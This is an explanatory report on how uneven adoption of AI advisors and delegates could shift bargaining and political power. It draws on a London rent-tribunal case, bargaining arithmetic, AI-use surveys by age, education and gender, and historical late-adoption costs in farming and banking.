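# How uneven use of AI advisors could shift political bargaining power

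## AI advisors, bargaining power and people who go without

Political bargaining power is the ability of a person or group to get a larger share of what public decisions distribute, such as money, permits, services, legal protection and officials' time. Chatbots offer a cheap new way to exercise it. People now use them to draft complaints and appeals, prepare for negotiations, write to representatives and find out what a landlord or government office owes them. Many others do none of this with AI, or will start years after their neighbours. Whether this will leave them worse off, economically or politically, is an open question.

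*Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) retells a south London rent dispute that the news site London Centric first reported. A tenant whom the article calls David paid about $3,400 a month (roughly £2,550) for a one-bedroom flat, and his landlord wanted another £17.92. David looked up similar flats on the property site Zoopla, then used an AI model to draft his paperwork, check his work and compile the evidence. A rent tribunal rejected the increase, found that David had already been overpaying and cut his rent by about $279 a month (roughly £210). Wilkins mentions no AI help on the landlord's side.

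AI was only part of the reason David could do this. Since 1 May 2026 the Renters' Rights Act has barred landlords in England from evicting a tenant for challenging an increase, and an application to the tribunal costs £47, according to *Rent increases for private tenants*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter. A tenant who loses now pays the higher rent only from the date of the decision, as Landlord Today's *Rent tribunal cases surge as tenants grab power* (2026) explains. Tribunals have also been cutting the increases landlords request in general. *Tribunals reduce landlord rent increases by 40% on average* (Loc, 2026) reports that landlords asked for 9.8% on average under the new law and got 5.8%.

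So a tenant without AI who applied might also have done well, but few tenants apply. Loosemore (2026), in *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI*, puts the share at roughly 0.1%, though he got that estimate from the chatbot Claude, so it deserves caution. He calculates that applying can save a tenant money even if the case is hopeless. On a typical rent of £1,500 a month, a 4% rise is £60, so if the tribunal takes four months, the tenant saves £240 for a £47 fee. Landlord Today gives a shorter average wait, 80 days in July, which would still save about £158. Loosemore attributes the low number of applications to the hassle of gathering evidence and an intimidating process. If he is right, AI may have helped David mainly by getting him to the tribunal at all.

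### Advisors, delegates and non-users

David had an *AI advisor*, an AI system that helps a person decide, argue, write or negotiate while the person still acts. An *AI delegate* acts for the person, for example by bargaining or filing without approval at each step. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargaining experiment with three AI roles. The Advisor proposes a move and the person decides, the Coach comments on a move the person has drafted, and the Delegate makes the moves. The Coach also counts as an AI advisor as defined above, since the person still acts. An ordinary chatbot session works like the Advisor, OpenAI's Study Mode like the Coach, and products such as ChatGPT Agent like the Delegate. Of the 243 participants, 44% liked the Advisor best and 19% the Delegate.

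A person using an AI advisor still has to read the draft, find the tenancy agreement, pay the fee and turn up. An AI delegate can take over most of these tasks. Loosemore built a demonstration website that helps a tenant prepare a rent challenge, and he thinks current agents will already carry out nearly the whole process for anyone who lets the agents read their messages.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that an AI delegate is a way for users to exercise rights they already hold and claims no new right of its own, much as a surrogate conveys a patient's decisions in a setting the patient cannot manage alone. They conclude that online services should normally let such agents in. But platforms currently have wide latitude to block them, and a delegate is of little use where the other side will not deal with it.

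A *non-user* is a person who uses neither advisors nor delegates, whether by choice or for lack of access, skill or need. A *late adopter* takes up a technology after most others have. Neither is necessarily in a weak position. Wilkins points out that corporate landlords often have teams of attorneys on standby. A landlord with a good solicitor and no chatbot is a non-user at no obvious disadvantage.

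AI users also affect non-users in different ways. David's landlord bargained directly against him. A neighbour who accepts every rent increase never meets David, but if AI brings the tribunal thousands of extra applications, that neighbour will wait longer for a hearing one day. A *spillover* is a gain or loss that one person's use of AI causes for someone who does not use it, and it can reach people who have never heard of the dispute.

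### Where the politics comes in

People put pressure on public bodies by voting, complaining, lobbying, organising with others and threatening to withdraw their support. AI affects some of these more than others. It may change how people vote, but it cannot lawfully give anyone a second vote, while complaints and objections have no such limit. eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* describes Objector, a British service that charges £45 to produce objections to a planning application in minutes, citing the relevant policies. Residents can now object without spending a weekend on it or hiring a planning consultant. People who might have lived in the new homes often don't live nearby and have no particular application to follow, so they are less likely to write in.

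Organised pressure and the threat to leave depend on people finding one another. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help by spotting grievances that many users share and coordinating complaints or a joint exit. For example, a charge too small for one customer to contest may be worth contesting if ten thousand customers act together.

Private deals matter here because public decisions set their terms. By passing the Renters' Rights Act, Parliament improved the position of every tenant with a rent increase to contest, including those who don't use AI. A group that loses influence over such laws will later get worse terms in private deals, even if its members negotiate well.

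### The arithmetic of a deal

A standard formula from bargaining theory makes it possible to say exactly what AI help might change. Two sides divide a total. Each has a *disagreement point*, which is what it gets if they reach no deal. Whatever remains of the total after subtracting both disagreement points is the surplus, and the two sides split it according to weights that add up to one:

what a side receives = its disagreement point + its weight × the surplus

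In a rent dispute, the disagreement point is the tribunal's likely ruling, minus the cost and delay of getting it. The bargaining weight covers everything else that affects the deal, such as skill, information and nerve. Theorists often interpret it as patience, because the side that finds waiting easier can hold out for more. That interpretation fits Loosemore's remark that AI agents have all the time in the world.

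Suppose there are 100 units to divide, both disagreement points are 20 and the weights are equal. The surplus is 60, and each side gets 20 + 30 = 50. Now one side starts using AI. That side learns what it could get elsewhere, or how to appeal, so its disagreement point rises to 30. It also argues better, so its weight rises to 0.6. The surplus shrinks to 50, and the non-user gets 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40.

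AI might also enlarge the total, for instance by finding trades that both sides had missed. If the total grows to 130, the surplus is 80 and the non-user gets 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 52. That is more than the original 50, although the non-user's share has dropped from half to 40%. The non-user breaks even at a total of 125.

| Case | Total | User's disagreement point | Non-user's disagreement point | User's weight | User gets | Non-user gets |
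|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| AI improves only the disagreement point | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| AI also improves the weight | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
| The total grows as well | 130 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 78 | 52 |
| The non-user's disagreement point also falls | 130 | 30 | 15 | 0.6 | 81 | 49 |

The last row adds a spillover. If many AI-written applications lengthen the tribunal's queue, a landlord who cannot collect the higher rent while waiting has a worse disagreement point. A five-unit drop in that point turns the non-user's small gain into a small loss, even though the total is larger.

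These numbers are illustrative, and any of the assumed changes might not happen. A dispute over one sum of money, such as rent, has a fixed total, so whatever the tenant saves, the landlord loses. The total is more plausibly able to grow when the parties can trade several things, and in the game that Zhu and colleagues ran, delegates raised the surplus of players without AI help by 21.6%. The user's bargaining weight might not rise either. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players who appeared to others as AI earned about 18% less, even when they were labelled as delegates for humans.

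Under the formula, if the non-user later adopts AI and makes the same gains, both disagreement points are 30, the weights are equal again and each side gets 50 again. The late adopter's only loss is then what it gave up before adopting AI. That loss is minor for a one-off purchase but considerable for something like rent, where this year's figure is the starting point for next year's.

### Counting who gets heard

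Public bodies often respond to many messages or claims at once, and rarely divide 100 units between two parties. A useful measure for these cases is the *representation ratio*, which is a group's share of the messages or claims an institution receives, divided by the group's share of the population. A ratio of 1 means that the group is represented in proportion to its numbers.

If half the population uses AI and each user sends three messages for every one from a non-user, non-users send 25% of the messages. Their share of messages divided by their share of the population is therefore 0.5, while the same ratio for users is 1.5.

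Both groups' ratios fall as AI spreads. If the threefold difference holds, non-users have a ratio of 0.83 when a tenth of people use AI, and they hardly notice. Their ratio drops to 0.36 when nine-tenths use it, and approaches one-third as use becomes nearly universal. Over the same range, from a tenth to nine-tenths, users' ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.07. Early adopters therefore get the largest advantage, and people who never adopt AI become most under-represented when almost everyone else has stopped gaining much from it.

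All of this assumes that both groups wrote equally often before AI, which is seldom true of real institutions. Suppose instead that the half who now use AI previously sent one message for every three from the other half, because they had less time or less confidence with official prose. Tripling their output brings both ratios to exactly 1. Here the same multiplier removes a gap, so the effect of AI on representation depends heavily on who adopts it. The ratios also measure only volume, so they miss any change in how much weight officials give each message. An official who suspects that a machine wrote most of them may give each one less weight, which would hurt people who wrote their own.

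### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, version dated August 2026) offers a finer scheme than the crude division into users and non-users. It covers AI agents, meaning systems that pursue complex goals with significant autonomy, and defines agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to such agents and from differences in their quality and number.

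Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. The agent has to be on sale, legal and technically accessible, and the person has to be able to afford it, read its language and use its interface. Sharp and colleagues stress that a person with access to a chatbot's underlying model still needs other software and some expertise to set up a working agent. They also acknowledge that some people choose, for ethical or practical reasons, not to use agents.

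Quality covers intelligence, speed, reliability, the ability to use outside tools and data, and disposition. An aggressive agent, for example, may do well in a negotiation and badly at customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because tool use determines whether a system can act or only advise. Users can easily miss poor quality. Bouzekrai's (2026) *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, a law student's account of a university housing clinic, describes a client who arrived with nine confidently worded legal grounds against her landlord, evidently influenced by AI. The underlying problems were real, but some of the advice was incomplete and some was significantly wrong. Such a client may misjudge her disagreement point and turn down an offer she should accept.

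Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can run at once. Several agents can try different approaches to the same task, although the returns may diminish sharply when the agents are similar. In politics, quantity also determines how many messages one sender can produce. Sharp and colleagues warn that well-resourced actors could overwhelm public consultations with swarms of agents.

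Sharp and colleagues also claim that agents differ in kind from earlier technologies, for two reasons. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. Agents may also negotiate and bid against one another directly, so that the side with the better agent wins contests that used to depend on the people involved. The claim is plausible but still mostly a forecast, since they call technologies such as automated negotiation "novel and largely unmeasured". Rich people and large firms have also delegated at scale for centuries, to lawyers, brokers and lobbyists, and agents most clearly change the price of doing so.

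### Two expectations

The hopeful view rests on that fall in price. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy have now, and so shift power away from the platforms, firms and institutions that set the terms. Objector's founders say they want to "level the playing field". A 2026 High Court case fits this view. Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens, two tenants in their 70s who could not afford lawyers, faced losing their home in a dispute over electricity charges. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports that they lost at trial, prepared an appeal with AI legal software and won.

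The opposite view is that AI help entrenches existing advantages. Sharp and colleagues, who think either outcome is possible, describe how this could happen. Affluent people could buy premium agents that guide them through health care and the courts. Public services could begin to assume that every applicant has an agent, so citizens without one would fall behind and early advantages would compound.

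People who expect AI to equalise bargaining power tend to compare the user with a stronger opponent, such as a tenant with a landlord who has a solicitor, while those who expect it to entrench advantage tend to compare two people in similar positions, only one of whom has a capable agent. Both can be right about the same building, because David closes some of the gap with his landlord and also moves further ahead of the neighbour who paid the increase.

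They also disagree about facts, such as whether the stronger side adopts AI just as quickly, in which case David's advantage may not last, and whether findings about advisors carry over to delegates. Several workplace studies have found that AI tools help the least experienced staff most, which favours the equalising view, but Sharp and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for agents that run whole tasks with little human input.

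## Who adopts new technology late or never, and who goes without AI

David's neighbour, who accepted the rent increase, might start using an AI advisor next year or never. A late adopter eventually stops losing ground to users, but someone who never adopts AI may not. A survey on a single date can't distinguish the two, since both would answer that they don't use AI. Economists have a simple model of how technologies spread that helps tell them apart.

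### The adoption curve

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly while only a few people have tried the technology, speeds up as others follow them, and levels off once most of the people who will ever want it have it. The logistic curve is the usual formula:

share of people using it in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the share at which use finally settles (the ceiling), r is the speed of adoption, and m is the year when use reaches half the ceiling.

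Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this curve to the spread of hybrid seed corn among American farmers and summarized the differences between areas with three numbers: start, speed and ceiling. An area's start was the year its farmers planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids. His *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) explains why the three numbers varied so much.

Farmers in parts of Iowa started planting hybrid corn in 1936, and those in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for different localities, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most, so for years southern farmers had few good hybrids to plant. Farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids raised yields by roughly 15 to 20% in most places, which meant more extra bushels on land that already produced a lot. The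 share of corn land planted with hybrids levelled off close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt but at only 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where many farmers had good reason to do without hybrid seed because it didn't pay except on the better or irrigated land.

A late start creates a temporary gap in use between groups, while a lower ceiling creates a lasting one. Suppose two groups follow the same logistic curve to 100%, at a speed of 0.5 a year, which takes about eight years to go from 12% to 88%. If one group is four years behind the other, the gap peaks at about 46 percentage points, when 73% of the leading group and 27% of the trailing group use the technology, and then closes. If the groups instead start together at the same speed, but use levels off at 95% in one and 75% in the other, the gap grows slowly to 20 points and stays there.

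| Years after the leading group is halfway to its ceiling | Gap from a four-year delay (points) | Gap from ceilings of 95% and 75% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 10 |
| 2 | 46 | 15 |
| 4 | 38 | 18 |
| 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 2 | 20 |

After two years, the delay looks three times as serious as the low ceiling, but six years later it looks half as serious. Even if the delayed group catches up in use, it may not recover what it lost in the meantime, and Griliches thought a lag alone could cause long-run differences in regional income. He also found it hard to tell whether an area adopted slowly because its people were poor or because hybrid corn was less useful on its land, since the two usually went together. It is similarly hard to tell whether a group adopts AI slowly because it is poor or because AI is less useful to it.

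### Who stayed offline

As internet use spread in Britain and Sweden, the people still offline were increasingly old, less educated, in poor health or isolated. *The emergence of a "digital underclass" in Great Britain and Sweden* (Helsper and Reisdorf, 2016) compared surveys from 2005 to 2013. About 60% of people in each country were online in 2003, rising to 78% in Britain and 86% in Sweden ten years later. In Britain in 2013, people without qualifications were 17 times more likely never to have gone online than people with higher education, after adjustment for age, work and other characteristics. In Sweden, people with only basic qualifications were more than ten times more likely never to have gone online than people with higher education, and people who lived alone were more than twice as likely as those who lived with someone.

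The people in this group changed from survey to survey, so the surveys provide little evidence about whether particular people stayed in it. Helsper and Reisdorf also could not test whether the changes between surveys were statistically significant. But the pattern is what we would expect if better-off people go online first, and it persisted. *Online but still falling behind* reports that about 90% of EU adults used the internet in 2020, but 24% of people with little or no education did not.

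If AI spreads as the internet did, the last non-users will disproportionately be people officials seldom heard from even before AI. These non-users also have the lowest representation ratio.

### Who uses AI now

Estimates of AI use vary widely, largely because surveys count different things. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* (Ford and Ford, 2026) reports 57%, based on 7,209 responses to the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey. That figure covers households in which anyone had used an AI tool in the past two months, so people who don't use AI may count as users if someone they live with does. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that in 2025, 33% of people aged 16 to 74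 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months.

| Share using AI (%) | US adults (Pew) | US households (Household Pulse) | EU residents (Eurostat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49 | 57 | 33 |
| Youngest group | 66 (18–29) | 69 (18–29) | 64 (16–24) |
| Oldest group | 23 (65+) | 37 (70+) | 7 (65–74) |
| Lowest income group | 41 | 39 | – |
| Highest income group | 66 | 76 | – |
| Least educated group | – | 42 | 22 |
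| Most educated group | – | 80 | 49 |
| Men | 50 | 61 | 35 |
| Women | 47 | 53 | 30 |

AI use differs widely by age and education in every survey that measures them. In Ford and Ford's regression, which compares people who are alike in other respects, respondents aged 70 or over were 33 points less likely to report using AI than those under 30, and people with a graduate degree were 26 points more likely than people who never went to college. Black and Hispanic respondents did not differ significantly from white respondents once the regression accounted for income, education and age. Asian Americans reported high use in both US surveys, with 70% using chatbots in Pew's.

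Income is harder to interpret. Ford and Ford found that households on $25,000 to $50,000 used AI about as much as poorer ones, other things being equal, while those on $150,000 or more were 21 points ahead of the poorest. They conclude that the divide comes from differences in skills and education, and that subsidizing access would not address it. That conclusion seems premature, given how much income still matters above $50,000 in their own results. But the income gap may partly reflect occupation, which their regression leaves out. A lawyer has more use for a chatbot at work than a cleaner does. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, had data on occupation from a survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Better-paid workers used AI more, but the difference disappeared once Suh and Oh controlled for occupation, education and other characteristics.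 Age and education still mattered. Workers in their twenties were 32 points more likely to use AI than those in their fifties, and four-year graduates were 13 points ahead of people who had finished only high school.

AI use differs as much between countries as it does between some groups within them. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 56% of Norwegians and 48% of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 20% of Italians and 18% of Romanians.

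The Italian figure is a useful check on *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), which found that 80% of 1,906 Italian speakers had used a chatbot in the past year. The researchers recruited respondents through social media, messaging apps and news outlets, and 69% of them were graduates. The 80% is therefore not a reliable estimate for Italy as a whole, but comparisons within the sample are still informative. Women's odds of using AI were 60% lower than men's, and the gap between them grew with age, from 5 percentage points among people under 35 to 17 among those 65 and over. The odds of using a chatbot nearly doubled with each related tool a person had already tried, such as machine translation or a voice assistant.

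None of these characteristics determines whether a given person will use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption in the United States as "widespread but shallow". In most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so people who do very similar work often differ in whether they use it. People with a grievance may also differ from the general population in their use of AI, and the Household Pulse list of purposes has no separate entry for complaints or appeals.

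### Frequent use and stronger models

Most of these figures count occasional users, such as someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe last month. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily. Men are more likely than women to be daily users (27% against 20%), although nearly equal shares of men and women use chatbots at all. Of the Korean workers, 63.5% had tried generative AI, 51.8% had used it for work, and 37.4% had used it in the week before the survey.

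*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) followed more than 30,000 employees in American workplaces and found that the share who frequently used AI rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Since 2024, the growth has come mainly from occasional users who became frequent ones, and little has come from new adopters. Frequent use was in the low 40s per cent among senior leaders and the low 20s among staff without management duties, so the people who already have more say at work are also getting more practice with AI.

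People also differ in what they use AI for. Ford and Ford found that older and less educated users put AI to fewer purposes, while income made little difference except at the very top. In the Italian sample, people with some training in AI were more likely to use it for writing, learning and ideas, but using it for companionship or looking things up did not depend on training. Drafting an appeal is closer to the writing and learning tasks.

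Few households pay for AI. About 3% did in February 2026, according to Bank of America customer records reported by New England Public Media (2026). PNC Bank's figure, reported in CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, is about 2%. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens*, which uses card spending data, found that about 5% of consumers with incomes above $150,000 were paying in early 2026, compared with between 2.4% and 3.7% in each lower income band. Employers and universities pay for many other people, so the bank figures understate access to the better versions, particularly among office workers and students.

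Paying users get higher usage limits and more advanced features, but not access to every model. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reports that in 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small number of trusted organisations, and that OpenAI first gave its Sol model to selected partners. ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, so nearly all of them used the free version. How much this matters for bargaining depends on the task. A free chatbot may be enough for writing a letter to a landlord, but someone relying on one is less likely to match an organisation that runs many strong agents at once.

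### Barriers, indifference and refusal

People who don't use AI mostly say they don't want or need it. In a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten American non-users said lack of interest was a major reason. Worries about privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how to use it. In the EU, Eurostat found that 64% of non-users had no need of AI, 14% weren't sure how to use it, 9% didn't know the tools existed and 7% named privacy or security. Privacy looks minor in the EU partly because Eurostat asked only for the main reason, while Pew let people rate several.

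Deliberate refusal is less common than these answers suggest. Ford and Ford found that 32% of American non-users who gave a definite answer had actively opted out of AI. Savoldi and colleagues classed 59.5% of their 373 Italian non-users as deliberate and 40.5% as held back by lack of knowledge or skill. The Italian figure is higher because it includes people who saw no use for chatbots. So non-users include at least three groups: people who can't use AI or don't know about it, people who see no point in it, and people who object to it.

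The middle group is the hardest to interpret. A tenant who doesn't know that a tribunal can cut a rent will see no need for help applying to one. The internet surveys are another reason for caution, because non-users who said they weren't interested often reported other obstacles too. Helsper and Reisdorf report that when British non-users could name several reasons, lack of interest went from the least common reason in 2005 to the most common in 2011, and reached 94% in 2013. Yet about 70% still mentioned lack of access, much as before, and complaints about cost had not fallen either.

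The groups differ in what they say would change their minds. In Italy, 70% of those with a knowledge or skill barrier wanted support in understanding and using chatbots. Among deliberate non-users, 32% had no interest in ever using them, compared with 13% of the first group. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability.

Among people in the United States who don't use AI, income and education have little to do with who has actively refused it. Women in this group are 7.5 percentage points more likely than men to have refused, and people over 70 are 22 points less likely than those under 30. Most of the oldest non-users have therefore made no particular decision against AI. Remote workers are more likely than others to use AI, but those who don't are also more likely to have refused it.

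Stephany and Duszynski (2026) argue in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* that women use AI less partly because of a reasonable judgement about its harms to society. They analysed 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024, in which 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least weekly. The gap was 16.8 percentage points among people who worried about AI's effect on mental health, and 45.7 points among those who also understood AI well. The latter gap is hard to explain if women use AI less only because they lack skill or confidence.

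Stephany and Duszynski then built statistical models to predict who used AI weekly. Concern about social risks was one of the two best predictors for women in every age group, but ranked fifth for men under 36. The models predicted use only moderately well. Because the survey questioned different people each year, it cannot show that worry keeps women from using AI, and some men may worry less because they already use it. The most extreme gender gaps also come from small subgroups, and not every subgroup had a large gap. Among people who worried about both mental health and jobs, the gap in personal use was only 6 points.

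Women's hesitation about AI extends to politics. *The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025) reports that in a 2025 survey of Californians, 41% of men but only 25% of women thought AI would support them as informed voters and citizens. Training alone won't persuade people who object to what AI does to others.

### Party differences

If one party's supporters used AI much more than the other's, officials might hear more from that side. In Pew's survey, 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots. But Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI at work at least a few times a week in the first quarter of 2026.

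Education accounts for most of the party gap in AI use, and party loyalty itself seems to have little to do with it. In Bloom and Makridis's sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans. When the researchers control for education, the gap is no longer statistically significant, and when they also compare people in the same occupation and industry, Republicans use AI slightly more.

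The controls explain the gap, but a legislator who counts letters doesn't adjust for voters' jobs or degrees, so the raw difference is the relevant one for representation. That difference is in AI use at work, though, and the same people may not use AI to write to their representatives.

### Which gaps are closing

The clearest change is in the gap between men and women. In the United States, men's lead in any chatbot use fell from 11 percentage points in 2024 to 3 in 2026, although it remains larger in daily use and in the Korean and Italian studies. Overall use rose from 33% to 49% over the same period, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). But in 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, and in 2026 it reported how many "ever use" one. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up might count only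 in the first figure, so the true rise may be larger. The change of wording may also have affected the gap between men and women.

There is less evidence on education and income, because Eurostat first asked about AI in 2025 and the Household Pulse questions were also the first of their kind. Paid use roughly doubled in a year in every income group that Consumer Edge tracks, which widens the gap in percentage points even if the ratio between groups stays the same. Other payment data show different growth rates, with 10% in Bank of America's figures and 155% in PNC's. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* found that typical AI spending grew fastest among households with incomes of $75,000 to $125,000, a sign that paid use is spreading beyond the richest.

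Whether the party gap in frequent use of AI at work has widened or narrowed also depends on the measure. The difference grew from 3.6 percentage points in mid-2024 to 5.1 in early 2026, while the ratio of Democrats' use to Republicans' fell from 1.38 to 1.20.

The data by age go back furthest. The appendix to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* gives the share of each age group that uses ChatGPT, though here too the wording changed in 2026.

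| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

People aged 30 to 49 have nearly caught up with the youngest group. Those over 65 have gained a little on the youngest since 2025, but they now trail the 30–49 group by 36 points, up from 17 in 2023. So far this looks like a delay of about three years, since the over-65s are now roughly where people aged 30 to 49 were in 2023. Fitting the logistic formula to the first and last rows, with a ceiling of 100%, gives a speed of about 0.6 a year for the over-65s and 0.5 for the 30–49 group. Older people are therefore adopting at least as fast as the 30–49 group did, but they started later.

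The early part of an adoption curve doesn't show where use will level off, but non-users' stated plans suggest a low ceiling. About 70% of American non-users told Pew they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 21% thought it likely. If all of that 21% did so, use would rise from 49% to about 60%. However, plans for one year are weak evidence about the next ten, and a ceiling can change. Griliches expected the ceilings for hybrid corn to change as breeders produced better hybrids. AI also already reaches some people who don't use chatbots, since 60% of US adults read the AI summaries in search results, 11 points more than use chatbots.

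## What late adoption of earlier technologies cost economically

If people over 65 are about three years behind in using AI, the cost to them depends partly on what everyone else does in the meantime. Earlier technologies affected non-adopters in at least three ways. Farmers with better seed and machinery grew more, which lowered the price every farmer got for crops. As customers moved to banking on their phones, banks closed branches that other customers still wanted. But when some life insurance buyers started comparing prices online, insurers charged less, and people who had never visited a comparison site may have paid less too.

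Comparing early and late adopters can easily overstate the cost of going without a technology. Late adopters are often disadvantaged to begin with, so many would be worse off than early adopters even if the technology had never existed. To separate the effect of late adoption from that existing disadvantage, researchers have to follow the same kind of people before and after others adopt, or compare places that adopted early with places that adopted late. The best studies of banking and insurance do this, but the evidence on farming is much weaker.

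### The agricultural treadmill

In 1958 Willard Cochrane, later the Kennedy administration's chief agricultural economist, described a "technology treadmill" that affects farmers differently depending on when they adopt a new method. A single farm is too small to influence the market price of its crop. The first farmers to use a more productive method therefore sell at the old price and make a windfall profit, as the farming website Weltagrarbericht explains. As others follow, total production rises and the price starts to fall. Farmers who still use the old method then earn less for the same work, so they have to switch or eventually give up farming. The last to switch get no windfall.

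Suppose many identical farms each spend $4,000 to grow 1,000 bushels of corn and sell them for $5 a bushel, making a profit of $1,000. A new seed raises a farm's harvest to 1,200 bushels at the same cost. People don't eat much more corn when it gets cheaper, so assume that for every 1% rise in total production, the price falls by 1.5% of its original level.

| Share of farms using the new seed | Price per bushel | Profit with new seed | Profit with old seed |
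|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $5.00 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $4.85 | $1,820 | $850 |
| 50% | $4.25 | $1,100 | $250 |
| 90% | $3.65 | $380 | −$350 |
| Almost all | $3.50 | $200 | −$500 |

A farm gains by switching at any stage, because the new seed always gives it another 200 bushels to sell. Yet once every farm has switched, each makes $200 instead of the original $1,000, and corn buyers get the whole benefit. A farm that keeps the old seed starts losing money when two-thirds of farms have switched. If adoption spreads evenly over ten years, the first farm to switch makes about $11,000 in that time and the last makes about $2,500. Both earn the same after that, so the last farm never makes up the $8,500 difference.

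Farm prices moved broadly as Cochrane expected. Teigen's US Department of Agriculture report, *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, describes how technology expanded supply faster than population and income growth expanded demand, lowering prices and farm income. *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005), from the Canadian agricultural policy institute CAPI, gives the same explanation for the long decline in agricultural prices.

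The cost of lateness to a particular farm is harder to measure, partly because the farms that do worst disappear from the data. Researchers who compare only the remaining farmers miss those whom falling prices drove out, as well as those who left for better work. *Mechanize or exit farming?*, a study of tractor hire among smallholders in Nepal, therefore treats leaving farming as a separate outcome.

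Prior disadvantage also makes the cost of late adoption hard to measure. Between 1920 and 1969, Black farmers fell from 14% of all farm operators in the United States to 4%. *King and Cochrane* (Hutchins and De Marinis, 2025) links this decline to both the agricultural treadmill, in which falling prices squeeze farmers who adopt new technology late, and racial discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. A farmer who can't get a loan will be late to buy a tractor, but will also struggle for reasons unrelated to tractors. The decline therefore doesn't show how much damage late adoption did by itself.

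Early adoption did not guarantee safety either. *Revisiting Crisis by Design* (2020), from the American advocacy group IATP, reports that many farmers who got on the treadmill and expanded later filed for bankruptcy. In the example above, a farm that borrowed to buy the new seed when profits were $2,000 might be unable to repay the loan after profits fell to $200.

Farmers can also lose when others adopt a technology, even if they have good reason not to adopt it themselves. The western Kansas farmers who did without hybrid corn still had to compete with Iowa's bigger harvests.

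### When banks closed their branches

Bank customers who preferred to visit a branch lost out when others began banking by phone. The two groups weren't competing, but they depended on the same branches. In *Bank competition amid digital disruption*, Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied the spread across the United States of 3G mobile networks, which were fast enough to make banking by phone practical. Coverage rose from 4% in 2007 to 86% in 2018 and reached some counties years before others in the same state, so the researchers could compare counties that had 3G with those still waiting. The figures below come from their working paper, first circulated in 2022.

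Full 3G coverage reduced the number of bank branches in a county by 1.4%. It also raised the number of banks serving the county by 2.7%, since banks could now lend there without opening an office. More than twice as many branches closed in counties with younger populations as in counties with older ones, so an older person with young neighbours was more likely to lose a branch than one with old neighbours. According to UCLA Anderson Review, relatively more branches also closed in higher-income counties, so local poverty alone does not explain the closures.

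After 3G arrived, a bank with an average number of branches for its deposits raised its savings rate by 0.07 percentage points relative to the benchmark federal funds rate, and cut its rates on various consumer loans by between 0.07 and 0.37 points. Banks that relied much more heavily on branches did the opposite, lowering savings rates and raising loan rates. Their customers valued branches and now had fewer to choose from. This lowered the customers' disagreement point, so these banks could offer them worse terms without losing many of them.

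These changes are small for most customers, since 0.07 points on savings of $10,000 is $7 a year. Access to banking changed more. People under 45 became 24.9% less likely to be unbanked or underbanked (having no bank account or still relying partly on financial services outside banks), while people over 45 became 12.6% more likely. Both effects were especially strong in households with incomes below $30,000.

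Jiang and colleagues also modeled the market to estimate how much customers gained or lost overall. For every dollar on deposit, young savers gained 0.95 cents and older savers lost 7 cents. These estimates depend heavily on the model because they put a money value on convenience as well as interest, so older savers did not literally lose 7% of their money.

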